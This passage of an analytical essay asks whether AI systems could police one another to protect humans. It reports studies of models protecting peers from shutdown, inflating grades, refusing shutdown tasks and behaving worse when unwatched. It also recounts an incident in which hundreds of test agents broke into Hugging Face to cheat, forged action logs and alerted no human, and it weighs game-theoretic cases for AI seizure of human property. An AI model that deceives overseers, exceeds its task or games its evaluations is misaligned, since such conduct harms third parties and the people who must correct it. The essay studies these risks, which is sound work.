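Other researchers repeated the experiments in 2026 on five of the eight models. They confirmed in most scenarios that models do more for peers with a better history, though the size of the effect was less certain. Their rates were within 10 percentage points of the originals for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but some differed by more than 20 points for Gemini 3 Flash.

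A follow-up experiment replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job if the model gave a low score, and kept the shared history the same. Across the four models tested, protection of the human and of the AI did not differ significantly. This is evidence against the idea that current models side with other AI systems as a group. They seem to be lenient towards colleagues, whether human or AI.

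An AI judge that favours those it knows is unfit to enforce rules, even if some of them are human. An enforcer would deal with the same AI systems every day and might never exchange a word with most of the people it protects. If familiarity produces leniency, the systems it polices would get most of the benefit, even if the enforcer had no loyalty to AI. Rotating enforcers, or hiding their past dealings with a suspect from them, might help. Human courts have a similar rule that judges step aside from cases involving people they know.

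The models mostly recognized that they were going against their instructions. The replication used another AI model to classify Kimi K2.5's written reasoning in runs where it misbehaved. In 99% of those runs, Kimi K2.5 had recognized the conflict with its instructions and given a reason for going ahead. Clearer instructions may not be enough to prevent misbehavior if a model already understands its current ones.

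It is unclear whether more capable models will be better or worse at policing one another. In the Qwen3.5 family, which ranges from 2 to 397 billion parameters, larger models generally protected their peers less, though the decline was uneven. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect peers more, but had the opposite effect on GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

Training can also change the form of the behaviour without reducing it much. The replication followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. Its rates for the four kinds of misconduct added up to 16.3 percentage points at the first stage and 15.1 at the last. Its rate of copying the peer's weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while its tendency to behave worse when unwatched rose from 0.7 to 5.0 points. A developer who tested only for copying would have concluded that training had largely solved the problem. One small model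 is thin evidence, but this result is a reason to test an enforcer for several kinds of leniency at once, including kinds nobody has trained it to avoid.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes refused the task instead of cheating, because they considered it unethical to shut the peer down. A refusal is much less dangerous than a false report, since the humans in charge know about it and can assign someone else. But if every available enforcer refused, the violator would keep running. The objection may even be a good one if the violator is a digital mind with moral status. Enforcers might be more willing to pause such a system and store its weights than to delete it, and for many breaches a pause would be enough to protect people.

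### Choosing between a peer and a human

A model's leniency towards another AI system is weak evidence of whose side it would take in a conflict if that leniency does humans no harm. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* therefore had models choose between an AI peer and a human partner called Sarah Chen. The model had to free up space on a server that held both the peer's weights and a file that mattered to Chen. In one version the file contained her research data, and in the others it contained personal documents, including visa and tax papers. A second server had room for only one of the two. The peer and Chen had identical histories with the model, and each had a trust score of 9.5.

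In several runs, some models avoided the choice by moving one of the company's own backups off the second server to make room for both files, so the researchers had to add a version with different files. In another run, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to delete an archive of customer transactions that the company was keeping to meet record-keeping rules.

An enforcer should often look for a third option. In the earlier example of the town short of water, the best outcome was for the data centre to pipe in water from elsewhere. But these models helped the two parties familiar to them at the expense of one that had no part in the choice. An enforcer with the same tendency could protect both a violator and the humans it had dealt with by taking resources from humans it had never met. The floor covers every human, so an enforcer has to consider people outside the case it is judging.

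The stakes in this experiment were also far lower than in a violation of a human rights floor. Losing a tax return is a nuisance, and a model that saved its peer's weights instead of a dataset might still choose a human's life over the peer. A preference for Chen would also prove little, because Chen had a trust score of 9.5 and most people would have no score. A better test would make the model choose between a trusted peer and a human stranger.

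### Seven hundred attackers and no report

In July 2026, AI agents had many opportunities to judge one another's conduct outside a staged experiment. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It meant to isolate the agents from each other, but some discovered they could leave messages in a shared software store. They used these messages to organize a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Two of the three researchers work at METR, an AI evaluation group, and one works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

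About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most of the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had received a task they could not complete in the permitted way. They wanted to cheat and hoped to learn from Hugging Face's data how the test was scored. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 mentioned this motive and 21 mentioned helping other agents. These counts come from an AI classifier that the investigators did not have time to check closely.

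Agents knew that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that the attack was out of bounds but that its task was impossible, with "peers doing it", and carried on. Participation rose from about 20% of the active agents to over 90% after one found a way in. Neutral systems in the earlier examples behave similarly when they join the side they expect to win, although the attacking agents sought information rather than safety.

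Wijk and colleagues found a few exceptions:

- One agent recognized the activity as malicious and decided to have nothing to do with it.
- Another held back from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, because it saw huge ethical risks, but went on using stolen credentials.
- A third asked the board whether it could email a real person to request access to data. A fourth vetoed the idea as manipulation of an outsider, and the agent that had asked obeyed.

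The agent that refused outright did what a law-following system should do, but it did not act as an enforcer, because it let the attack continue. The agent that cast the veto did enforce a rule against another agent, but it had also found the stolen credentials and worked out how to get data from Hugging Face's servers. It objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a company. An enforcer might likewise defend one part of the human rights floor firmly and overlook another, so testers would have to check its response to each kind of breach.

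No agent alerted a human. The investigators searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents thought reporting was not their job. Others saw no way to reach a human and did not look for one. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority. For example, one agent noticed a private key in some records and asked the board for urgent containment.

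Eric Drexler's case for groups of AI systems that check each other relies partly on the chance that one honest member will warn humans. If 1,200 agents had each had an independent 0.25% chance of raising the alarm, at least one would have done so about 95% of the time. The agents were not independent, because nearly all were copies of one model and could read what the others had written. That makes it less surprising that none raised the alarm, but it also means that adding more copies would have done little to change the outcome.

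None of these agents had the job of policing the others, and OpenAI had given them no obvious way to report a problem. Their silence shows what to expect from AI systems with no such duty, but an agent with a clear duty and a direct line to a human might have spoken up. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the same agents would have done something more harmful.

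### How the agents policed each other

The agents enforced rules, but the rules served their own project. They developed conventions for claiming tasks, putting holds on shared equipment and vetoing other agents' plans. In one case, an agent wanted to replace a file belonging to another agent that had stopped responding. It looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file only after nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. In other cases the rules were a formality. For example, one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan.

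After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages with cryptographic keys so that others could check who wrote them. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages in the period Wijk and colleagues examined. At least one agent acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

Within days, agents that nobody had organized were settling disputes, following precedent and guarding against forgery. This is encouraging, because enforcers would need all of these abilities. But the same skills helped the agents attack a third party more effectively, so AI systems can evidently develop the institutions of mutual policing without any interest in protecting humans.

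Several agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing the test, so that others could learn from the results. A coordinating agent had recruiters look for volunteers with little budget left, and the recruiters sometimes pressured them heavily. One told a reluctant volunteer that it had already spoiled its own chances and that the information would save hundreds of others. The volunteer hesitated, cited fairness to the group, and apparently went through with the experiment.

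Bostrom and Shulman's concern about minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a collective goal therefore now has some empirical support, although these agents gave up only a test score and the rest of a run, and many believed they had already failed. Their shared goal arose because many agents had the same problem and found each other; nobody had assigned it. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received assignments that originated with a single coordinator. A violator in that position could direct many systems that would never have started a breach themselves.

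The agents also worked on ways to falsify the log of their actions, because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read it. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those in the investigation, contain false entries. The entries that investigators found were small, obvious tests aimed at the scorer, and agents rarely showed any interest in hiding from humans. Enforcers would still have to assume that a suspect can falsify its own records, and would need evidence from sources the suspect does not control.

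### AI investigators that take the suspect's side

No human could have read all the evidence in the time available. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the message board held about 1.2 million relevant entries. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which used around $400,000 in computing credits over six days and wrote more than a thousand pages of reports. The humans checked samples but had to trust much of the rest without checking it.

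The analysis agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators found that these agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing without questioning it. For example, one of the attackers had submitted a harmful change to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent description, and the analysis agent that reviewed the submission did not make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the attacker had obtained approval from the other agents on the board.

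That second opinion is a serious mistake for a judge because it treats the consent of fellow attackers as an excuse. The investigators noticed no outright lies and thought different instructions would have reduced many of the problems. But they could not rule out deliberate deception and were not confident they would have caught it. Their own findings have the same weakness, because Sol searched the transcripts for agents that considered alerting humans.

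This can happen without collusion. A model that reads a long account of someone's reasoning may come to share it, and may find the account more persuasive when the reasoning resembles its own. *Great Models Think Alike* (2025), which studied other tasks, found that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as their abilities improve. A panel of enforcers from several developers would be safer than a panel of copies of one model, but by less than the number of developers suggests.

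### What developers tell models to do

Developers can at least give models the duty that the agents at OpenAI lacked. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, Claude should report rogue behaviour by any AI system, including itself, to the humans responsible for it, even if they haven't asked. If they ask Claude to evaluate other models, including its own copies and successors, it should do so without special leniency.

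These instructions describe much of what an enforcer would do while humans are in charge. They would have applied to the message board, and they rule out the inflated grades in Potter and colleagues' experiments. But they require a model to inform humans, who then decide what to do. If humans had lost the power to respond, an enforcer would have to decide for itself when to act and how much force to use. Developers have good reason not to train current models to act this independently, since a model that acts against other systems on its own judgement is hard to control.

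Developers also train models to work together, which can conflict with policing. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and that this might explain why they followed requests from the board. The investigation did not cover whether it did. An enforcer must follow instructions from a legitimate partner and refuse the same instructions from a stranger, but many agents on the board did not try to tell the two apart.

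Some evidence suggests that rules work better when someone enforces them. *Institutional AI* (2026) placed AI agents in a simulated market where they could gain by colluding. A written ban on collusion made no reliable difference, but collusion fell sharply when an outside system looked for evidence of it and imposed penalties under published rules. This supports the basic idea behind mutual policing, that sanctions can restrain AI systems when their own values don't. However, the agents had no way to bribe, threaten or overpower the system that punished them, so the experiment did not test whether enforcers can withstand such pressure, which is the hardest part of their job.

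### Testing an enforcer that endorses the floor

None of these experiments pits a capable system that endorses human rights against others that reject them. In Potter and colleagues' study, an honest grade served a company's policy on unprofitable software, and no human's safety depended on the grade. A model could give great weight to human life and still disobey such a policy. The agents at OpenAI were trying to pass a test, and nobody had trained them to protect anyone from other AI systems.

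Researchers could come closer with existing methods by giving a model a trusted peer, as Potter and colleagues did, but having the peer cut off a simulated town's medicine instead of losing money. They could then vary what the peer offers for silence, what it threatens, and whether the victims are strangers. The high rates of peer-preservation would matter much less for mutual policing if leniency disappeared once lives were at stake, and much more if a model trained to value human life still protected the peer. Mixing enforcers with non-endorsers in different proportions would also be useful, because the agents on the message board show how quickly a model's conduct can follow the group's.

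Mutual policing has to work when humans can no longer punish an enforcer that betrays them. This is the most important condition to test and the hardest to reproduce, because researchers can always switch off their own experiment. A model that realizes this may behave well only because it expects humans to be watching. It is also difficult to hide that a situation is staged. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* reports tests on realistic servers in which agents in 16 runs looked inside the peer's weight file and found that it was almost entirely zeros. In two of those runs, the agent also discovered the script that was faking the file's size. The paper reports no major change in behaviour as a result, but a more capable enforcer would probably notice such clues more often and could draw its own conclusions from them.

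## Whether self-interest could replace endorsement

Because it is hard to test whether an AI system endorses human rights, relying on self-interest would be simpler. If AI systems stood to lose more than they gained by attacking humans, they might leave humans alone without caring about them, and might even stop other systems from attacking. Enforcers would then not need to value the human rights floor for its own sake.

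### Preferring law to values

The economist Robin Hanson made this case in 2009 in "Prefer Law to Values", a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He had just attended a workshop where most of two dozen experts agreed that future robots must have the right values, and he thought they had missed the larger point. He argued that people who had to emigrate would choose a country for useful work, cheap goods and protection from theft and violence, not for how its citizens answered surveys about their values. Those who were retiring would worry less about work but would still need the country to respect their property.

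Humans among far more capable robots would, like those retirees, live on income from what they owned, and Hanson expected the robots' economy to be rich enough to make this comfortable. The robots would have to use the same law among themselves as with humans, so that they could not easily discard it. Comparing robots to immigrants, Hanson saw a danger that newcomers to a democracy might vote to overturn the law, and that very unhappy ones might revolt.

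Responding to Hanson, Katja Grace pointed out that outsiders can check whether a powerful agent follows a simple rule much more easily than whether it has good values. An inspector can find out whether a company gives its workers toilet breaks, but can hardly establish that its break policy is the best one by everybody's values. Similarly, anyone who could read a land registry could see whether AI systems were leaving human land alone.

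However, AI systems may have less use for law than people do. The University of Oxford's *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture on practical ethics, argues that people need general rules partly because they have limited memories, favour their friends and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these weaknesses might decide each case on its merits, and could see little reason to leave good land to humans. This objection is strongest for systems that coordinate almost perfectly, since systems that keep secrets and cannot fully trust each other's promises would still need rules.

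### Peace through trade

Hanson distinguished an early period, in which robots and humans would be useful trading partners, from a later one in which humans would have few skills to offer. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains how trade could keep the peace in the early period. It proposes giving capable AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, which companies already have.

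Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. The developer gains by shutting down or retraining a system whose goals differ from its own, and the system can pursue those goals only if it prevents this. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side can either attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or leave the other alone. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

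| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000 each. The exact figures are illustrative.

Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because a system that already expects humans to shut it down has nothing more to lose. Enforcers would have the same problem with any system that humans planned to delete. A mutual promise not to attack would not help either, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

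Courts can enforce small contracts, though, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. Suppose each exchange earns each side 3 units, and either side can still attack at any time. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001 units, which is more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a side expecting an attack should still attack first. Their figures imply that peace needs either a lot of trust or a lot of trade. Suppose each side must choose at the start between attacking and completing a series of exchanges. If the series has 1,667 exchanges, a side should trade only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the other will trade too. With 2,000 exchanges it needs to be more than 50% sure, and with 5,000 only about 9% sure.

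The model also leaves out the chance that trade will stop. If each exchange had a 0.1% chance of being the last, each side could expect about a thousand exchanges. These would be worth only 3,000 units, so a side would gain more by attacking. A foreseeable end to trade is worse. Salib said in episode 44 of the AI safety podcast AXRP that if both sides can see that trade will soon stop being worthwhile, they will expect a war at that point. Each then has a reason to strike first, which brings the war forward to the present.

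Trade can continue only while humans have something that AI systems want. Salib and Goldstein think AI systems will probably become better than humans at every job, but they hope comparative advantage will keep human labour valuable. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she gains by paying Betty $300, even though Betty takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI system short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers, even though its robots could do the job better, because the chips that control the robots might be more valuable elsewhere.

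Whether self-interest would lead AI systems to protect humans depends on which resource is scarce. Humans can live without AI chips but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein recognize that an AI system short of energy would do the maintenance itself and would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

Even if chips are the scarce resource, wages might be too low to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not whether the pay is enough. If a thousand accountants competed to do Alice's tax return, the $300 she pays might fall to $5. A strong enough system would not have to pay at all because, as *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* notes, nobody has to trade with people they can rob or force to work.

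Salib replies to this kind of worry that robbery also has costs. The United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources with little military difficulty, but it buys Guatemalan coffee instead because trade works well for both countries. The example is reassuring only for people who produce something others want to buy, so people who produce nothing would need some other protection.

### Protection for people with nothing to sell

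Grace at first doubted that law could protect humans from much stronger robots, but later came to agree partly with Hanson. Grace objected that the obvious argument for robots stealing human land covers only one robot and one human, and leaves out how all the other robots would react. On that argument, a robot should take a human's land whenever it could use the land better and the improvement would outweigh its losses from the theft.

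Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants until a stronger one forms. On Grace's account, law ends this cycle because a very large group commits in advance to side with anyone others try to dominate. Anyone who attacks a weak victim then has to fight the whole group.

Grace gives two reasons for members to keep this commitment. Neither depends on human nature, but both assume that no agent is stronger than all the rest combined. First, a large plot is hard to keep secret, since even those who refuse to join risk punishment if they don't report it. Second, a successful robbery makes the next one easier, because everyone now expects more support for it. The robbers are then in a smaller society with a record of robbing minorities, and they could be in the next minority robbed.

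Compassion and conformity may also help sustain human law, and AI systems might lack both. Grace suggested looking at people whom most others would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities, to see how much protection remains without compassion. Grace suspected that law still helps them considerably but had not examined the evidence. Grace also noted that people can steal from a minority under the guise of justice.

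Assadi develops the idea of a dangerous precedent in *The case for AI property rights*. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, Assadi does not assume that AI systems will want human labour. Assadi argues that AI systems would have a reason to respect human property even if humans lived entirely on rent and dividends. Secure property is a focal point, a rule that each party follows because it expects the others to follow it.

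Assadi's main example is Alaska, which has about $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to remove Alaskans' rights, and would easily win a war against them. Seizing and dividing this wealth would give every other American roughly $3,000. Assadi accepts that this does not happen partly because other Americans care about Alaskans. But he thinks the main reason is that nobody's property would seem safe afterwards, and people who expect to lose their savings have little reason to work or invest.

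The historical evidence for such a collapse comes from War Communism, the Bolsheviks' policy between 1918 and 1921 of seizing industry and farm produce. In *48*, a later episode of the same podcast, Assadi told Filan (2026) that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. A civil war caused some of the damage. The Bolsheviks also took property from people whose work the economy needed, whereas AI systems might rob people who produced nothing. Filan argued that robbing only humans would not discourage any of the workers who mattered to the economy.

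Assadi argues that robbing the unproductive would frighten any AI system that expected to become unproductive itself. In an example with three types of AI, A is the least capable and C the most. While A systems still have jobs, they might not mind a rule that the unproductive lose their property. But better systems will eventually replace them, and the A systems will then depend on their savings, as humans do. Even C systems that nobody could threaten might hold back from robbing the unproductive, because the A and B systems they employ could go on strike or demand higher wages.

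Filan doubted that this would always be enough. Stronger AI systems could destroy weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, whereas someone who conquers Alaska cannot turn the land into copies of themselves. AI systems might also never become obsolete if upgrading them is easy. Assadi replied that computers are easier to wreck than land, so threatened systems could wreck their own and leave nothing worth stealing. How well this would work depends on the security of future data centres, which both agreed is an open question.

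### What a precedent costs

A simple calculation shows how strong the fear of a precedent has to be. Suppose an AI system owns 100 units of wealth and would gain 1 unit by joining a seizure of everything humans own. It would gain about this much if humans owned 1% of all wealth and the robbers divided it in proportion to what they already had. Let *p* be the amount by which the precedent raises the system's risk of later losing its own 100 units. It should refuse to join if

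100 × *p* > 1

An added risk of more than one percentage point is therefore enough to protect the humans. Suppose the precedent has a 20% chance of leading to another seizure, and this system has a 10% chance of being a victim if one occurs. The added risk is 2 percentage points, so the system expects to lose 2 units to gain 1, and it refuses.

The less humans own, the easier it is to protect them through fear of a precedent. If they owned 0.01% of all wealth, the system would gain only 0.01 units by taking it, and an added risk of a hundredth of a percentage point would deter it. If humans still owned half of all wealth, the system would gain 100 units, doubling its own wealth, and even a large added risk might not stop it. Fear of a precedent would therefore be least useful early on, when humans own the most, although they would also be better able to defend themselves at that stage.

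This calculation assumes that the seizure will not happen unless the system joins. If enough others have already agreed, they will set the precedent anyway, so a system that refuses gives up 1 unit without reducing its own risk. If its refusal has a one in ten chance of stopping the seizure, the precedent must add more than 10 percentage points of risk for refusal to be in its interest. A system might therefore sincerely hope that nobody robs humans and still take its share when others do.

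Punishing systems that join in robbing humans could solve this problem, but systems that don't value humans will punish them only if they expect enough others to help. If they expect most others to join the robbery, they will want to join it too. Either expectation can sustain itself, so anything that might shift every system's expectations at once endangers humans.

### A clean line between humans and AI systems

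Grace worried that an obvious boundary between humans and AI systems could let the AI systems act together against humans without organizing a risky plot, because each could guess that the others would side with their own kind. A clear boundary also makes robbing humans a less frightening precedent. If everybody sees it as a special case, AI systems have little reason to think they might be next.

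In the example above, suppose a clean line between humans and AI systems reduces the chance of another seizure from 20% to 1%. The results for three systems, each with 100 units to lose and 1 to gain, are:

| System | Chance of being a victim of the next seizure | Added risk without a clean line | Added risk with a clean line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly obsolete | 50% | 10 points, so it refuses | 0.5 points, so it joins |
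| Typical | 10% | 2 points, so it refuses | 0.1 points, so it joins |
| Most advanced | 1% | 0.2 points, so it joins | 0.01 points, so it joins |

Even the system with the most to fear joins the robbery when there is a clean line. The most advanced system joins even without one, unless it would lose more than 1 unit to a strike or other punishment.

One of Assadi's comparisons unintentionally supports this concern. Assadi likens a future in which humans no longer own AI systems to the abolition of slavery, after which people still owned other things but not slaves. Although abolition was just and robbing humans would not be, abolition shows that a society can end one category of property without making the others insecure, as long as the difference is clear to everyone.

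In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to distinguish easily between robbing humans and robbing each other. If AI systems saw robbing humans the way people see taking eggs from a hen, doing it would set no precedent for robbing each other and would add almost no risk.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city governed by ordinary mice. By law, the mice own most of the property, and the human residents must obey whatever the mice decide by running across a board with options written on it. Nobody could predict exactly when or how the arrangement would end, but Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that the humans would soon have nearly all the power. They think a world in which humans legally own almost everything but are surrounded by much more capable AI systems would be similarly unstable.

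The comparison is less convincing as a prediction about humans who own little. Mice cannot make a contract, report a theft or understand what they own. Assadi points out that humans can communicate with AI systems, and that large differences in ability do not usually lead to robbery within a shared legal system. Amazon is far better organized than someone selling ice cream on a beach, but the seller is safe from it. Still, human courts protect the seller, and human voters control the courts. The seller might not be as safe if Amazon's machines ran the courts and the elections.

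Assadi also asks why a conflict would set all AI systems against all humans. Most natural divisions never lead to war, and rival alliances might each include both humans and AI systems. An AI system that attacked every human would then attack some of its own allies, customers and business partners.

Such ties could form if AI systems entered the economy gradually. Assadi expects this because systems that surpass everyone at some tasks still fail at ordinary ones. They would spend years working alongside humans and saving under human law. By the time they no longer needed human help, their wealth would depend on the same legal system. Rapid self-improvement by AI software would cut this period short, and in January 2026 Assadi put the chance of that at 5–10%. Assadi's argument, like Grace's, would fail if a single system became dominant.

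Grace recommended keeping the line between humans and robots blurred by having both live under the same laws, since separate legal systems would divide them from the start. A wide variety of robots and human–machine combinations would also help, as would trade and friendship between the two groups. Assadi adds that denying AI systems rights would give them all the same grievance and make "AI versus humans" a more obvious division.

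As further safety measures, Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems the rights to copy themselves freely, improve themselves and keep their workings private, because each could upset the balance between AI systems and humans. These precautions are sensible, but they would sharpen the legal distinction between the two groups by treating every AI system differently from every human.

Even if the law treated humans and AI systems equally, a capable AI system could still tell them apart. If both owned shares in the same companies through the same funds, it could work out within moments which shareholders were human. Integration would give AI systems more to lose by attacking humans while humans had useful allies, but it would protect humans less once AI systems could replace them in every alliance.

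### Policing in insect colonies

Honeybees police one another without concern for rights. The queen lays most of the eggs, but workers can lay unfertilized eggs that develop into males. According to *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004), other workers eat these eggs within hours, and some ants mutilate workers they catch laying.

In the 1980s, Ratnieks and other biologists explained this by how closely the workers are related to different males. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons as 1/2, and to other workers' sons as

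1/4 + 1/(2*n*)

where *n* is the effective number of males the queen has mated with. If she has mated once, the second figure is 3/4, so workers pass on more of their genes by letting each other's eggs survive. If she has mated with ten males, it is only 0.3, and they do better by eating the eggs. The two figures are equal when *n* is 2, so on this theory policing pays if the queen has mated more than twice.

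*Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, by Hammond and Keller, compares this explanation with the idea that egg-laying workers make the colony less productive. Hammond and Keller surveyed 50 species of ants, bees and wasps, and found that queens produce most of the males however closely related the workers are. That suggests the colony's efficiency also matters. On either explanation, the workers are protecting something they share.

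Frank's models show why a common interest is necessary. Policing costs the individuals who do it, so it spreads only if enough of the benefit returns to them and their relatives. In one model, a small amount of policing can become established if

*r* < 1 − *c*

where *r* is how closely group members are related and *c* is the cost of policing. If the cost is 0.2, policing spreads only in groups whose relatedness is below 0.8. Close relatives already restrain themselves, so policing adds little. Among distant relatives, competition does so much damage that even expensive policing can be worthwhile.

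*Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (Frank, 1995) concluded that self-restraint alone could not have produced increasingly complex societies, and that mutual policing was necessary. By analogy, AI systems with very different goals might gain the most from policing each other.

Humans would benefit from mutual policing only if the AI systems counted them as part of the group. Honeybees that police their own colony also steal honey from weaker colonies, and AI systems could likewise punish theft from each other while stealing from humans. Insect colonies therefore support Hanson's belief that selfish agents can maintain order, but they fit Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction about outsiders just as well.

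Frank also describes hosts that suppress competition among the smaller organisms living in them, because that competition consumes resources the host could use. AI systems that benefited from humans might protect them in a similar way, but the protection would cover only what made humans useful, just as a farmer protects cattle from thieves and wolves but still has them slaughtered.

Frank also found that strong individuals do most of the policing, because it is a relatively small burden for them. Among AI systems, this would leave most of the policing to the most advanced ones. They also have the least to fear from a precedent, so they would be the least reliable protectors of humans unless they had some other motive.

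### Which parts of the floor self-interest could cover

A precedent is most effective if AI systems need the same protection that they would be taking from humans. They would want secure property if they owned any, but they have no bodies that can starve. The protections in the floor therefore differ in how much help they could get from self-interest:

| Protection for humans | Similar interest of AI systems | Likely strength of self-interest |
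|---|---|---|
| Keeping what they own | Keeping their own property | Fairly strong without a clean line |
| Not being killed | Avoiding deletion, especially once obsolete | Moderate without a clean line |
| Freedom from slavery and confinement | Keeping their own wages and freedom | Moderate if someone could still force them to work |
| Freedom from torture and bodily experiments | Little, unless they can suffer in similar ways | Weak |
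| Freedom from overwhelming manipulation | Avoiding forced changes to their own goals | Weak, because the methods differ |
| Food, water and a habitable environment | Almost none | Weak beyond what humans can buy |

Property law could support some of the other protections. If AI systems could inherit or claim a dead person's land, killing the owner would be an easy way to steal it, so systems that wanted secure property would have a reason to forbid such killings. That reason would be much weaker if the victim owned nothing.

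Property rights can also be secure while the floor is seriously violated. Slaveholding societies protected property, including property in people. A company could experiment on prisoners without taking anything they owned. A very persuasive system could get people to sign away their homes and savings, and every transfer would look like a valid contract.

Respecting property would not keep everyone alive, either. Suppose a person needs 1 unit of income a year to survive and investments pay 5% a year. Someone with 20 units of capital could live on the returns, but someone with 2 units would earn only 0.1 a year and would starve after spending their capital. Billions of people own little besides their ability to work, so they would be in danger if wages disappeared, even if no AI system stole from them. While humans still controlled governments, those governments could give everyone enough capital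 to live on. Secure property would then protect many more people, as long as they kept what they received and prices did not rise beyond their means.

Self-interest could still make the enforcers' work easier. Neutral systems would otherwise side with the likely winner, but if they feared for their own property, they might refuse to join an attack on human landowners. The enforcers would then have to defeat only the violators. The same systems would have much less reason to stay out of an attack on people who owned no land, so those people would depend on enforcers that valued human life for its own sake.

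## What history shows about strong parties protecting weak ones

People who own nothing that AI systems want would need protectors willing to protect them at a loss to themselves. Strong human groups have sometimes had to decide whether to do this for weaker ones, so history offers some evidence about whether such protectors appear and what outcomes they accept. The most expensive known example is Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade.

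### Britain and the slave trade

In 1807 Parliament banned British subjects from trading in slaves, and Britain then spent sixty years trying to stop everyone else from doing so. Britain had a lot to lose. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) reports that British ships carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and that British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar. By 1850 the colonies' share of world sugar production had fallen to 15%.

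Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 British people died in Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, mostly from disease, and that the campaign cost an average of 1.8% of national income a year. For comparison, between 1975 and 1996 rich countries gave 0.23% of their income in aid that recipients could spend where they liked.

Very little of this went on policing, as patrols, diplomacy and courts cost about 0.05% of national income. Almost all the rest came from lost trade, lost customs revenue and higher sugar prices, so the estimate mainly measures what Britain lost by obeying its own rule while competitors ignored it. AI enforcers could suffer similar losses if respecting the human rights floor meant staying out of a profitable business that non-endorsers were free to enter.

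The Royal Navy's patrols rescued few of the slave trade's victims. The Conversation's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships* reports that the navy released nearly 200,000 people, while slavers took an estimated 3.2 million from West Africa between 1808 and 1863. The number released was about 6% of the number taken. If slavers lost a similar share of their voyages, the trade would have stayed profitable unless each capture cost them about fifteen times the profit of a successful voyage. They could also avoid searches by switching to the flag of a country that had not given Britain the right to stop its ships.

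Britain did more to end the slave trade by pressuring the buyers than by patrolling for slave ships. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarizes research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that the patrols were modestly effective at best and that the big change came when Brazil, the largest remaining market, banned the trade in 1850. British warships had entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships that June, and the ban followed by September. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain with eliminating about 80% of the trade, but that figure includes the effect of coercing Brazil and Cuba. AI enforcers might similarly achieve more by threatening whoever profits from a breach than by chasing the systems that carry it out.

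Britain was more cautious with countries that could hurt it. In 1841 it claimed a right to check whether ships flying the American flag were entitled to it, then backed down when the United States objected. In 1845 it suspended a search agreement with France because French anger over it was damaging relations. Enforcers that could defeat most violators might likewise tolerate breaches by the few that could hurt them in return.

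### Why Britain kept going

Most Britons thought slavery was immoral by the mid-eighteenth century, but Kaufmann and Pape find no significant group that wanted to act against it before the 1780s. So the difference between complying with a rule and enforcing it mattered among people too.

The people who did want to act were mostly Protestant Dissenters, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, who resented the power of the Church of England. Kaufmann and Pape argue that these Dissenters were willing to sacrifice so much because they saw slavery as part of a wider corruption of English society and feared that God would punish the whole nation for it, not because they were concerned for Africans as equals. Many knew little about African cultures and had little respect for them.

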